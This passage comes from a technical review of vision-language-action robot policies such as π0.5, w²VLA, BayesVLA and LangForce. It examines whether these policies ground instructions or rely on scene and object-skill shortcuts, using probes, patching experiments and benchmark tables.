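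Shi and colleagues point out that a knockout tests whether a connection is necessary under that intervention. It does not show that the connection is sufficient or that it causes failures in normal use. Copying internal states from one run to another can test sufficiency. Zhang and colleagues describe such an experiment by Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026), who copied image tokens into π0.5 from a run with a different instruction. This could redirect the arm to the other object, so image tokens can carry enough information to change the destination.

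### Information that is present but does not steer the arm

Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what a network's states contain. They train a simple classifier to predict a property, such as the requested object, from those states. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the states contain that information in an easily accessible form.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) combined probes with behavioural tests. They kept LIBERO Object scenes unchanged but requested a different visible object. π0.5 attempted to pick up the requested object in 13.0 per cent of trials and the original target in 86.5 per cent. For GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, the figures were 1.3 and 96.5 per cent. (As in Fang and colleagues' test, going to the original target may reflect either a scene shortcut or an instruction shortcut.) Probes nevertheless identified the requested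 object almost perfectly in both models, before and after fine-tuning.

The policies had therefore retained the identity of the requested object. But this is weak evidence of grounding, because the probes used the states of the instruction tokens, and the instruction names the object. A network could preserve the word "butter" without linking it to anything in the image. Zhang and colleagues' measurement of attention from name to object comes closer to testing that link, and their cuts test whether the arm's movements depend on it.

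A policy can also encode information about a misleading cue without using it to control the arm. Gerigk and colleagues' training remedy stopped most of their policies from following the planted cue, but probes could still identify the task from the image tokens.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the action tokens, using attention weights and the size of the information transmitted. In π0.5, instruction tokens contributed 26 to 28 per cent of the total on LIBERO, about 10 per cent on a real robot and under 2 per cent in RoboTwin. They describe this contribution as weak, but the measure covers only the direct pathway and counts any part of the instruction that arrives through image tokens as visual. A larger direct contribution would not necessarily be an improvement, because the direct pathway did more harm than good in Zhang and colleagues' tests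 on moved objects.

The two papers' findings about where π0.5's attention goes seem to conflict. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the request changes from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the object's name stays on the tomato sauce, and the robot picks it up. Zhang and colleagues found that in scenes with a new request, the name's attention to the requested object was typically 4.5 times the image average. The choice of example may explain the difference, since BBQ sauce is the object whose name did not attract attention in Zhang and colleagues' test.

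Attention maps can also fail to reflect large differences in behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues closed the direct pathway, π0.5 reached objects that had been moved more than twice as often, but the attention from its action tokens to those objects rose by only about 4 per cent. Shi and colleagues found that the patch receiving the most attention showed the robot or a relevant object in 96 per cent of steps for OpenVLA and 63 per cent for π0.5, although π0.5 was much more successful on the same tasks.

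Fine-tuning also changed how π0.5 organises its instruction states. Jiang and colleagues compared 60 combinations of scene and requested object. Before fine-tuning, states with the same requested object tended to cluster together. Afterwards, states in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. One would expect this if the policy had learned a scene shortcut, but the researchers acknowledge that their analyses do not establish what causes the failures.

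### Restoring the original state

Wulff and Cangelosi (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026) used activation patching, which replaces an internal state instead of blocking a connection. They first ran the policy with the original instruction and saved its states. They then ran it with an altered instruction, restored the saved state at one layer and measured how much the prediction error changed. If the error falls, that layer carries information from the instruction that helps predict the demonstrated movement.

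They applied this to the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 moments from recordings of the Long tasks. The altered instructions used synonyms, more general words, opposite directions or the names of absent objects, or were empty. Substituting every layer separately is slow, so they mostly used attribution patching, which estimates each substitution's effect from the slope of the error, and then checked selected layers with real substitutions.

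The estimates for GR00T N1.7 correlated closely with the real effects (r = 0.95). The instruction mattered most in the early layers, and reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects. These reversals barely changed the overall pattern of similarities between internal states, so a small internal change can have a large effect on the action. Naming an absent object had about as much effect as using a synonym. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that naming absent objects changed the predicted actions less than naming other visible objects did.

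For π0.5, the correlation was only 0.09. The estimates for reversed directions had the wrong sign, predicting that restoring the original state would increase the error, whereas the real substitutions reduced it. Conclusions about π0.5's layers that rest on the estimates alone are therefore unreliable, though the real substitutions also had strong effects in early layers.

Wulff and Cangelosi never ran the policies on a robot or in simulation. They measured error against the original demonstration, even when they had changed the instruction. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right", a policy that correctly turns right will therefore have a large error. Their results show that the instruction affects the predicted movement, but not whether the policy obeys the new instruction or the unexpected words merely disrupt it.

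## Trials of policies that handle the object's location and the skill separately

Zhang and colleagues made π0.5 better at reaching moved objects by blocking the instruction's direct pathway after training. Other groups have designed policies that keep the object's location and the skill separate from the start. If the part of the network that produces movements receives a location instead of a name, it cannot associate the name with the object's old position. If it receives the skill separately from the object's appearance, it may be able to apply the skill to a different object. But most of these designs leave other pathways open, which the policy can still learn to use during training.

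### Two visual streams in CLIPort

*CLIPort* (2021) describes an early policy of this kind. The policy takes a top-down colour and depth image of a table and outputs two gripper poses, one for picking something up and one for putting it down. A network scores every pixel as a place to pick, and the robot picks at the highest-scoring one. The policy then cuts out a small square around that point, rotates it to 36 orientations, compares its features with those of every part of the scene, and puts the object down where the match is best.

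These scores come from two visual streams. The semantic stream, which represents what things are, uses a frozen copy of CLIP, the network trained to match images with text. The stream multiplies the visual features at every position by a vector that encodes the instruction, so that places matching the words stand out. The spatial stream, which represents where things are, receives depth as well as colour and learns only from robot demonstrations. *CLIPort* loosely compares this division to a hypothesis in psychology that the human brain uses separate pathways to recognise objects and to guide movements towards them.

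The networks are convolutional. As in Geirhos and colleagues' example of the stars and moons, this should make it hard for them to tie a word to a fixed location. A single model trained on ten simulated tasks could also apply a word such as "pink" in a task whose demonstrations had included neither the word nor pink blocks. But the design suits only tasks that a robot can perform with two poses, and neither stream represents a skill.

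### Filtering the image by the instruction

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OTTER*, used frozen CLIP features in a policy that produces continuous movements. Their policy, also called OTTER, does not pass on all the image patches. It first filters them by the instruction:

F = softmax(L Vᵀ / τ)(V + P)

L has one row for each token of the instruction, and V has one row for each image patch, all scaled to length 1. P encodes the position of each patch. For each token, the softmax turns the token's similarities to the patches into weights that add up to 1, and the filter outputs the weighted average of the patches. The output for "cup" therefore consists mainly of features from patches that look like a cup, together with their positions. The temperature τ controls how strongly the filter favours the best match, and it is the only part of the filter that training adjusts.

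The rest of the policy condenses the filtered features from each camera into a single token, combines this with the robot's state and a summary of the instruction, and predicts the next 12 actions. The filter discards much of the background, which should weaken the scene shortcut, but the policy can still learn two other shortcuts. It can use the summary of the instruction to associate "cup" with a remembered place, and it can associate a cup's appearance with lifting because the filtered features still show what the object looks like.

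Huang and colleagues tested OTTER and OpenVLA on a real robot in 15 tasks that involved new objects or new combinations of object and destination. They varied the target's position and added two or three distracting objects. In one task, a policy that had learned to poke a wooden block had to poke a radish. OTTER succeeded more often than OpenVLA. Tsagkas and colleagues object that the training data showed poking and pouring with several objects, so OTTER could learn that these skills did not depend on the object. They designed w²VLA (short for "where-what-VLA") for training data that showed each skill with only one object.

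### How w²VLA produces a movement

w²VLA receives a command in two parts, the name of a skill, such as "rotate 90°", and the name of an object, such as "banana". It starts from the robot's own recent states, such as the position of its gripper over the last eight time steps, and turns each state into a vector h. It then modifies these vectors in three stages. All the encoders for images and text stay frozen, which leaves about 55 million parameters to train, compared with over three billion parameters in π0.5.

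The first stage adds general visual information. The vision network DINOv3 encodes the image patches, a few trainable queries condense them into a short summary, and the state vectors attend to this summary.

The second stage adds the object's location. MetaCLIP2, a network similar to CLIP, encodes the image patches as the rows of a matrix V and the object's name as a vector e. Comparing the two gives a heatmap:

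m = softmax(V e / ζ), with ζ = 0.05

The heatmap has one weight for each patch, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the name matches one of 256 patches better than the others, which all match equally well. If that patch's similarity is 0.3 higher, it receives e⁶ ≈ 403 times the weight of any other patch, or 61 per cent of the total. If it is only 0.1 higher, it receives e² ≈ 7 times the weight, or less than 3 per cent of the total. The heatmap is therefore useful only if the frozen encoder matches names to objects clearly.

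A small network converts the heatmap into a vector σ, which modulates each state vector:

h′ = γ(σ) ⊙ h + β(σ)

Here γ and β are lists of numbers computed from σ, and ⊙ means multiplication element by element. If an element of h is 4, with a scale γ of 0.5 and a shift β of 1, its new value is 3. An attention layer then lets each state draw on earlier ones, and the network adds the result to h′.

The third stage repeats this modulation but computes σ from the name of the skill. A final network converts the modified states into a chunk of actions, and the robot carries out ten of them before the policy runs again.

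The object's name can affect the movement only through the heatmap. A banana and a carrot in the same place produce similar heatmaps, so in the second stage the policy has little opportunity to associate either one with a skill. The DINOv3 features, however, reveal which object is there. Tsagkas and colleagues therefore mask all of them with a probability of one half during training. When the features are missing, the policy has to rely on the skill's name to determine what to do.

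### Swapping skills between objects

To test for the object-skill shortcut, Tsagkas and colleagues set up four scenarios on a small real robot arm. Each involved two objects in varying positions, and the robot learned a different skill with each one from 16 demonstrations. The crossed tests swapped the skills between the two objects. The earlier example of the carrot and the banana was the first scenario.

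The training data gave the policies no reason to use the name of the skill, because the object's name already determined it.

The researchers ran each combination of object and skill six times. Each run could earn one point for interacting with the right object, one for performing the right skill and one for completing the task. The table gives scores as a percentage of the available points.

| Test | OTTER | π0.5 | w²VLA |
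|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pairs, average | 93.8 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| Swapped: move banana back / rotate carrot | 33.3 | 41.7 | 91.7 |
| Swapped: corn on plate / aubergine in bowl | 25.0 | 27.8 | 94.4 |
| Swapped: poke sponge / nudge toy car | 30.6 | 44.5 | 91.7 |
| Swapped: drop toothpaste on plate / move cucumber forward | 33.3 | 38.9 | 88.9 |
| Swapped pairs, average | 30.6 | 38.2 | 91.7 |

A policy that always goes to the right object but performs the wrong skill scores 33.3. The averages for OTTER and π0.5 are close to this, and Tsagkas and colleagues confirm that both policies usually found the right object and then repeated the skill they had learned with it. Because the scores include partial credit, π0.5's average of 38 does not mean that it completed 38 per cent of the swapped tasks. It earned 55 of 144 points over its 48 swapped runs, and would have earned 48 by only touching the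 right object in every run.

π0.5 was much better at finding objects here than in the LIBERO tests, where it usually went to a moved object's old position. The demonstrations may explain the difference. Unlike LIBERO's, they varied the objects' positions and so rewarded the policy for checking where the object was. The same data did nothing to discourage the object-skill shortcut.

The comparison between OTTER and w²VLA is fairly well controlled, because Tsagkas and colleagues gave both policies the same image-text encoder and training schedule. For π0.5, they froze the backbone and trained only the action expert, since training the whole model on so few demonstrations caused severe overfitting. They trained neither OTTER nor π0.5 with random masking, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of w²VLA's advantage comes from its architecture.

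Some of the skill names also specified a destination. In the second scenario, the plate was about ten centimetres to the left of the robot's base and the bowl about the same distance to the right. The heatmap showed only the vegetable, and the policy received "place on plate" as the name of a skill. w²VLA could have learned this skill as a movement to the left, without looking for the plate. It would then pass the swapped test but fail if someone exchanged the plate and the bowl.

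Two further tests changed the objects in the scene. One added three to five distracting objects to the first scenario, and w²VLA's score fell by 16.6 points on trained pairs and 13.9 on swapped pairs. The policy performed the requested skill in every run, but it successfully interacted with the target in only 66.7 per cent of runs, down from 100 per cent, because the gripper sometimes closed in mid-air.

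In the other test, the researchers replaced the corn and the aubergine with 12 different objects, including a lemon and a drinks can, and ran one trial with each. The score fell by only 8.3 points. w²VLA again performed the requested skill every time, and its failures came from grasping objects whose shapes differed from those in training. This is good evidence that the policy can apply a skill to an object it has never handled, as long as a similar movement works.

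### The contribution of masking and of the order of stages

Tsagkas and colleagues removed parts of w²VLA in the scenario with the corn and the aubergine, with the following scores.

| Version of w²VLA | Trained pairs | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No DINOv3 features | 66.7 | 52.8 |
| DINOv3 features, never masked | 100 | 58.3 |
| Masked features, skill before location | 100 | 55.6 |
| Masked features, location before skill (full version) | 100 | 94.4 |

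The policy without DINOv3 features and the one with unmasked features scored similarly on swapped pairs, but probably for different reasons. Without the features, the policy could not easily recognise the object, so it had little basis for an object-skill shortcut. It scored poorly even on trained pairs because its movements were imprecise. The policy with unmasked features handled the trained pairs perfectly, but often inferred the skill from the object's appearance.

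The version without masking still scored 58.3 on swapped pairs, compared with 25.0 for OTTER and 27.8 for π0.5. This suggests that the architecture itself weakens the shortcut. Masking added another 36 points. It might also have helped OTTER, whose features reveal the object's appearance in a similar way, but nobody has tested this.

The effect of the order is harder to explain. Applying the skill before the location gives the network the same information, yet the score fell from 94.4 to 55.6. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest that visual noise can trigger the wrong behaviour if the network has not yet located the target, and they compare this with people, who locate an object before they plan how to handle it. One of the two versions may instead have had an unusually good or bad training run. Each score on swapped pairs comes from only 12 runs of the robot. Repeated training would show whether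 the difference is reliable.

### Forty simulated tasks with perfect object masks

The swap experiment uses two tasks at a time. To test the design on a larger scale, Tsagkas and colleagues trained one w²VLA policy on all 40 tasks of the four LIBERO suites. The heatmaps did not work in the simulator. Over 3,775 steps of the Object suite, the patch with the highest weight was never on the target. Many simulated objects look little like what their names describe; the "cream cheese", for example, is a plain blue box.

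The researchers therefore replaced the heatmaps with exact object masks from the simulator, which also marked most destinations. A real robot would not have this information. They acknowledge that the results are an upper limit on what the location stage can contribute and do not describe a deployable system. The experiment tests whether the policy can use a correct location, but not whether it can link a name to an object.

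The instructions were also divided less cleanly than the two-part commands on the real robot. A language model had split each instruction into a skill and a list of objects in advance. In the Object suite, the skill was always "put in the basket", and only the masks differed between tasks. In the Spatial suite, the listed objects were always the bowl and the plate, and the skill contained the location, as in "pick up next to the ramekin and place on the plate". The policy could therefore associate a phrase in the skill with a remembered place, which is the instruction shortcut. In three of the Long tasks, the skill repeated the names of the objects, although Tsagkas and colleagues describe the two parts as disjoint.

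With the masks, w²VLA succeeded in 88.6 per cent of trials on the original tasks. The same policy was then tested on LIBERO-Plus without further training. The table gives success rates in per cent. The figures for π0.5 come from another group's evaluation, and those for OTTER are for the version with MetaCLIP2.

| Change | w²VLA with exact masks | OTTER | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 77.2 | 96.9 |
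| Reworded instruction | 88.6 | 20.6 | 86.5 |
| Lighting | 87.0 | 70.8 | 96.1 |
| Background | 87.5 | 68.6 | 95.2 |
| Image noise | 88.1 | 60.4 | 86.7 |
| Object layout | 67.3 | 52.3 | 86.0 |
| Robot's starting pose | 59.9 | 47.6 | 76.6 |
| Camera position | 9.8 | 49.1 | 72.0 |
| All changes | 69.7 | 51.4 | 84.6 |

w²VLA's score for reworded instructions is identical to its original score because the policy never received the new wording. The design assumes that an outside planner, a separate vision-language model, turns each rewording into the same skill and objects as before. OTTER and π0.5 had to interpret the new wording themselves. The comparison therefore shows what a perfect planner would be worth, but it does not test whether w²VLA understands language better.

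Changes in lighting, background and image noise had almost no effect. Training with masked features probably helped, since the policy had learned to work without those features. The exact masks also helped, because they stay correct in the dark and in front of any background, while a heatmap computed from the altered image might not.

When the layout changed, success fell by 21 points, although the masks still marked the right objects. Tsagkas and colleagues conclude that the policy could not adapt its movements to positions outside its training data. In the Spatial suite, the location phrases in the skill may also have sent the arm towards places learned in training.

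w²VLA's worst result came from moving the camera, which reduced its success rate from 88.6 to 9.8 per cent. The heatmap gives a position in the image, and the policy has to learn where that position is on the table. It learned this from images taken from a single viewpoint, so what it learned holds only for that viewpoint. After the camera moves, the mask still covers the cup in the image, but the policy sends the arm to the place on the table that this part of the image used to show. OTTER, which has the same encoder but no explicit heatmap, kept a success rate of 49.1 per cent. w²VLA's design removes one shortcut but makes the policy more dependent on the camera's viewpoint. Tsagkas and colleagues propose using a depth camera to convert the heatmap into positions in three-dimensional space.

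### Handling new wording inside the policy

In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) changed how the policy itself reads instructions, to help it cope with rewording without an outside planner. They trained policies on LIBERO's ten Goal tasks and tested them on rewordings of the same tasks. VLA-Adapter, a small VLA whose backbone changes little during robot training, succeeded in 98.2 per cent of trials with the original instructions but only 46.8 per cent with the rewordings.

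VLA-Adapter's backbone processes the instruction together with the current image. When Yin and Zhang replaced the image there with a fixed dummy, while the policy still received the real image by another route, success on reworded instructions rose to 61.6 per cent. They concluded that encoding words and image together makes the internal representation of a task less stable when the wording changes.

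Their remedy encodes the instruction with T5, a separate frozen text encoder, and gives the backbone the same sentence, "perform the task", every time. A new action module then learns to combine T5's output with the visual features. Success on reworded instructions rose to 70.9 per cent. Adding T5 while still giving the backbone the original instruction achieved only 47.3 per cent, so the improvement came from removing that instruction as well as from adding T5.

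A similar change raised SmolVLA's score from 4.5 to 49.1 per cent, but π0.5's only from 73.6 to 75.6. None of these tests required a new movement. They show that a policy can recognise ten familiar tasks more reliably, but not that it can follow an instruction for a task it has never performed.

### Drawing the target or the path on the image

Other designs also use a separate model to find the target, but pass its answer on as a drawing. In *HAMSTER*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters to output the gripper's path as a list of image positions, with marks where the gripper should open or close. A program draws this path on the camera image, and a smaller controller follows it, using depth information as well.

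This division lets the two parts learn from different data. The path model learned from 770,000 examples of pointing at objects or places, 320,000 simulated paths and 110,000 paths from existing robot recordings, none from the laboratory where the tests took place. The controller learned from 320 local demonstrations, in which the drawn path was the one the gripper had followed. It could therefore learn to follow the drawn path without learning what the instruction meant.

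Li and colleagues ran each policy 222 times on a real robot, across 74 tasks that included new combinations of object and destination, new objects, altered lighting and table textures, and indirect wording such as "sweet object" for candy. In the abstract, they report an average improvement over OpenVLA of 20 percentage points (50 per cent in relative terms), but in the results section they describe it as more than a doubling. Either improvement is substantial, but the average combines new instructions with new scenes.

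In a separate test, OpenVLA completed three of ten trials from the original camera viewpoint and none after the camera was moved. HAMSTER went from seven to four, or from ten to nine when its controller received the path as a separate image instead of a drawing over the photograph. A location marked on an image can therefore remain useful after the camera moves, although it did not for w²VLA. HAMSTER's path model had learned from many viewpoints, and its controller used a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, much as Tsagkas and colleagues propose for w²VLA. The two tests differed in too many other ways to show which of these mattered.

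Results from simulation are less favourable. Li and colleagues tested a controller called 3D Diffuser Actor with and without drawn paths under 14 kinds of visual change. Averaged over all conditions, the paths raised its success rate from 0.35 to 0.46. Much of this gain was a general improvement at the tasks, since the paths also raised the rate from 0.43 to 0.57 when nothing had changed. When the camera moved, the success rate fell further with paths (from 0.57 to 0.39) than without them (from 0.43 to 0.35), although the figures for the new camera position are uncertain.

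*VP-VLA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) marks only the target object and the destination in the image. A planner splits the instruction into steps and names the object and destination for the current step. A segmentation model finds them in the image, and a program draws a crosshair on the object and a box around the destination. The planner runs again only when the gripper opens or closes, because that is usually when a step ends.

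The controller receives the original image and the full instruction as well as the marked image, so it can still learn the scene and instruction shortcuts. The table compares VP-VLA on a real robot with QwenOFT, the same kind of controller without the marks. The egg carton figures include partial credit for neighbouring cells.

| Task | Condition | QwenOFT (%) | VP-VLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort waste into containers | Trained objects | 80 | 87.5 |
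| Sort waste into containers | New objects | 63.3 | 85 |
| Pick up an egg of a given colour | Trained colours and positions | 58.3 | 77.1 |
| Pick up an egg of a given colour | New colours | 29.2 | 75.0 |
| Pick up an egg of a given colour | New positions | 54.2 | 75.0 |
| Put an egg in a given cell of a carton | Trained cells | 70.6 | 91.3 |
| Put an egg in a given cell of a carton | New row and column combinations | 55 | 68.8 |

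The marks helped most when the instruction contained a new word. QwenOFT's success rate halved when the robot had to pick up a purple or green egg, while VP-VLA's hardly changed, because the segmentation model could already recognise these colours. New positions made little difference to either policy.

In the carton task, the researchers drew the boxes by hand. QwenOFT had to work out which cell "line 2, column 4" meant and VP-VLA did not, so the gap between their scores does not measure grounding. VP-VLA's own score fell by more than 22 points for new combinations of row and column, although the box showed exactly where the egg should go. The controller had evidently not learned simply to follow the box. It may still have been biased towards cells seen in training, or it may have lacked the precision to reach new ones.

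In simulated kitchen tasks with new objects, VP-VLA did better than QwenOFT when the objects started on a cutting board (60.8 against 50.4 per cent) or a placemat (54.5 against 41.5), but worse when they started on a tray (46.0 against 49.2) or a plate (53.5 against 61.0).

Drawing the marks helped little by itself. Wang and colleagues also trained the controller's backbone to output the coordinates of each mark. Without this additional objective, average success on all the simulated kitchen tasks was 49.4 per cent, compared with 48.8 per cent for QwenOFT, which had no marks. With it, the average was 53.8 per cent. Random masking played a similar role in w²VLA. In both cases, the architecture gave the policy a better source of information, but the policy made full use of it only when the training also changed.

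### Giving attention heads separate roles

*GuidedVLA* (Jia, Yang and colleagues) keeps location and skill in a single policy but separates them in the action expert. Attention layers contain several heads, each with its own attention weights. GuidedVLA adds heads to π0's action expert and assigns each group of heads a role. The new heads contribute nothing to the output at first, so training starts from π0's existing behaviour.

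The object heads learn to attend to the requested object or its destination. Training adds a penalty of −log m, where m is the share of their attention that falls on the correct patches. The penalty is 1.39 when a quarter of the attention is on those patches and 0.11 when nine tenths is. The skill heads learn to predict the current step, such as picking or placing. The depth heads receive no penalty, but can attend only to the output of a frozen network that estimates depth. Other models label the objects and steps in the training recordings, and people check the labels. The robot needs neither labels nor a planner when it runs.

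By one measure, this training raised the share of the policy's attention on the relevant object from 8.1 per cent in π0 to 84.0 per cent. The table shows how success on LIBERO-Plus changed.

| Change | π0 (%) | GuidedVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| Lighting | 86.0 | 94.6 |
| Background | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| Image noise | 82.4 | 85.2 |
| Object layout | 69.6 | 79.9 |
| Robot's starting pose | 39.8 | 51.4 |
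| Camera position | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| All changes | 68.2 | 75.4 |

GuidedVLA improved under every change to the scene or the robot, but not when only the instruction changed. Its object heads learn which patches to attend to from the original training instructions, so they get no extra practice with other wording. Jia and colleagues did not use LIBERO-Plus to request a different object in a familiar scene, so the results do not show whether better attention reduces the scene shortcut.

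The improvement also does not depend entirely on finding the right object, since the depth heads alone raised the total from 68.2 to 71.7 per cent. The object heads alone raised it to 73.4. These totals are not directly comparable with those in the w²VLA table. Tsagkas and colleagues report that π0 scored 53.8 per cent overall and only 15.8 per cent with a moved camera, so the two papers evidently evaluated differently trained versions of it.

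In RoboTwin, Jia and colleagues changed the instructions, the surroundings and the object positions at the same time. GuidedVLA raised average success on eight tasks from 77.4 to 90.6 per cent, but the test cannot show which of the changes it handled better. Some of the largest improvements came from depth information. On a task where the robot must press a bell at the right height, the depth heads alone raised success from 35 to 63 per cent.

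On two real robots, with six tasks and 20 trials of each, GuidedVLA raised success from 55.8 to 75.8 per cent in familiar conditions, from 44.2 to 67.5 per cent with distracting objects present, and from 57.5 to 79.2 per cent under new lighting. The gains with distracting objects and new lighting, 23 and 22 points, are only slightly larger than the 20 points in familiar conditions, so most of the improvement probably comes from handling the tasks better in general.

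## Trials of policies with a vision-only part and a language part

GuidedVLA and w²VLA give the object's location and the skill to different parts of the policy. BayesVLA, LangForce and APT instead divide the policy by source of information. One part predicts actions from the images alone, and the instruction then narrows the choice. All three designs start from the same formula, but their developers disagree about whether the vision-only part provides useful knowledge or a harmful shortcut.

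### Bayes' rule with two objects on the table

For an image v, an action a and an instruction ℓ, Bayes' rule multiplies the vision-only prior p(a | v) by p(ℓ | v, a) and divides the product by p(ℓ | v). The divisor is the same for every action, so it only scales the probabilities to add up to 1. Leaving it out gives

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ p(a | v) × p(ℓ | v, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor p(ℓ | v, a) is called the likelihood, and it is high if the instruction describes the action well.

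Suppose the image shows a cup and a spoon, both within reach, and demonstrators lifted each equally often, so the prior is 0.5 for each. The user says "lift the spoon". The language part gives this instruction a probability of 0.9 if the gripper goes to the spoon and 0.1 if it goes to the cup. Multiplying these by the prior gives 0.45 and 0.05, which become 0.9 and 0.1 when scaled to add up to 1, so the instruction determines which object the gripper goes to.

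If demonstrators had instead lifted the cup in 99 per cent of scenes like this one, the same language part would give products of 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for the spoon and 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for the cup, so the probability of lifting the spoon would fall to 8 per cent. With a perfect language part, which gave "lift the spoon" zero probability when the gripper goes to the cup, the policy would still choose the spoon. But if the prior gives the spoon zero probability, no language part can raise it.

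The formula holds for every policy, including one with a scene shortcut, so adopting it does not by itself improve a policy. The results depend on how developers train the two parts and what data they use.

### How BayesVLA chooses a grasp and a movement

Xu and colleagues (2025) divide each task at the moment of contact. Until then, the robot needs only a target pose for its gripper, because a motion planner can compute the path to it. BayesVLA's prior for this phase is AnyGrasp, an existing model that finds feasible grasps in a scene and never receives the instruction.

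The language part then scores these grasps. Like OTTER, it uses frozen CLIP features, and it multiplies each image patch by its similarity to the instruction. The candidate grasps attend to the weighted patches and the words, and the network outputs a probability for each grasp. AnyGrasp learned from labelled grasps, not from recordings of tasks, so one laboratory's habit of lifting cups would not bias it towards them, and it should come close to the even prior in the example.

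After contact, the robot needs a whole trajectory. Xu and colleagues had no general model to supply one, so they trained their own in two stages. In the first, a diffusion network learns to turn noise into movements using only the images. In the second, they add attention layers that bring in the instruction and the weighted patches, and train only these layers and the output layer. They usually split the demonstrations evenly between the stages, so that the new layers cannot succeed merely by repeating what the vision-only prior has already learned.

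This enlarged network predicts actions directly and has no separate likelihood. Xu and colleagues also tried a more literal version of the formula, in which a classifier predicted whether a movement fitted the instruction and the classifier's gradient steered the frozen prior. That version failed every pick-and-place test. The classifier worked well on the training data but gave wrong guidance after even slight changes.

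The argument for two stages is that the frozen prior has already learned what it can from the images, so the new layers can lower the loss further only by using the instruction. But the new layers also receive image patches, which they could use to improve the vision-only prediction. And if the scene determines the task, using the instruction won't lower the loss in the second stage either.

Xu and colleagues add that the instruction cannot be more useful to a network that receives the prior's summary of the image than to one that receives the image. This is true if the summary keeps everything that helps to predict the action, but not in general. In a laboratory where each task has its own camera angle, a summary that omits the angle would make the instruction far more useful. But training the prior to predict actions rewards it for keeping the angle.

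To make up for the lack of varied instructions in small datasets such as LIBERO, they first train both parts on other data, including simulated tasks with more varied instructions, and then fine-tune only the language part. For larger and more varied datasets, they pretrain only the vision-only part and then train both parts on the new tasks.

### BayesVLA's results

In the main simulated test, a robot must pick one of four objects and put it on a plate or in a bowl. Training used 10,000 demonstrations with 25 objects, in varying positions and camera angles. The table gives success rates in per cent. π0.5 has two columns because Xu and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, reported much higher scores for it on the same benchmark in their paper on APT.

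| Test | π0 | π0.5, 2025 paper | π0.5, 2026 paper | BayesVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known objects and containers | 26 | 48 | 84 | 84 |
| New objects | 10 | 38 | 70 | 56 |
| New containers | 10 | 40 | 86 | 60 |
| New objects and surroundings | 10 | 32 | 50 | 46 |

BayesVLA easily beats π0.5 on the 2025 figures, but on the 2026 figures it only matches π0.5 on known objects and does worse elsewhere. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether the factorisation beats ordinary training.

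A comparison within BayesVLA is more informative. When Xu and colleagues trained the post-contact network in one stage instead of two, success with new containers fell from 60 to 48 per cent, but the other three scores changed by at most 4 points. One would expect two-stage training to help with new containers, because that is the condition in which the movement after contact has to follow an unfamiliar word.

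In another test, the policies learned to open ovens and drawers and then had to open a microwave. BayesVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of trials and π0.5 in 10 per cent. Handles were the main difficulty, and BayesVLA had a pretrained model for finding contact points, so the result is mostly evidence of better grasping.

On LIBERO-PRO's Object suite, pretrained BayesVLA succeeded in 21 per cent of trials after the objects moved (17 for π0.5), 10 per cent when the instruction named a different object (1 for π0.5) and 81 per cent in new surroundings (73 for π0.5). Without pretraining, it scored 1 per cent in new surroundings, so the factorisation alone did not make it robust to a new scene. The 10 per cent for new instructions may also overstate how well BayesVLA follows them. The version of π0 that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged 9.4 per cent by succeeding on only one of the suite's ten tasks,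 although Xu and colleagues' version scored 0 on the same test.

Xu and colleagues compared BayesVLA with π0.5 on a real robot in 110 trials of ordinary pick-and-place, 60 of putting an object into a fridge and closing the door, and 80 of picking an object out of clutter. Each combination of object and setting had ten trials. Both policies did well with known objects in the first two tasks. With new objects, π0.5 more often took the wrong one, such as an aubergine instead of grapes, which are also purple, and it sometimes closed the fridge without putting anything in. BayesVLA made fewer of these errors, but in the clutter task it did no better than π0.5 with new containers, partly because it pushed the aubergine off the work area.

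### LangForce: hiding the instruction by changing the order

Lian and colleagues keep the vision-only part and the full policy in one network. They start from QwenGR00T, a VLA with a four-billion-parameter backbone, and add 64 trainable query tokens to the backbone's input. These collect information from the tokens before them. The action expert receives only the query tokens' final states, whereas π0's action expert can draw on all image and text tokens.

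In this backbone, a token can attend only to earlier tokens. The order of the input therefore controls what the queries receive:

- image, queries, instruction: the queries can use only the image
- image, instruction, queries: the queries can use both

During training, every example passes through the backbone in both orders, and the action expert learns to predict the demonstrated movement from each set of query states. In the image-only order, the action loss changes only the action expert, so it does not train the backbone to choose tasks from the scene. When the robot runs, LangForce uses only the order in which the queries follow the instruction, so the extra branch adds no computation.

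The aim is to reward actions that reveal something about the instruction beyond what the image shows. By Bayes' rule,

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | v, a) − log p(ℓ | v)

If the instruction raises the probability of lifting the spoon from 0.5 to 0.9, the left-hand side is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits. If the image alone already gave 0.9, it is zero. The total loss is

L = 0.7 L(image and instruction) + 0.3 L(image only) − 0.1 R

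The two L terms on the right are flow-matching losses, and R is the difference between the two log-probabilities of the instruction. Because R is subtracted, minimizing the total loss pushes R up.

### LangForce's results

On SimplerEnv, LangForce succeeded in 66.5 per cent of trials and QwenGR00T in 55.2 per cent. Lian and colleagues ran 480 trials per task for LangForce but took the scores of existing models from published results. QwenGR00T's four task scores are all exact multiples of 1/24, so each probably comes from 24 trials. That would make its average uncertain by several percentage points, though the 11-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

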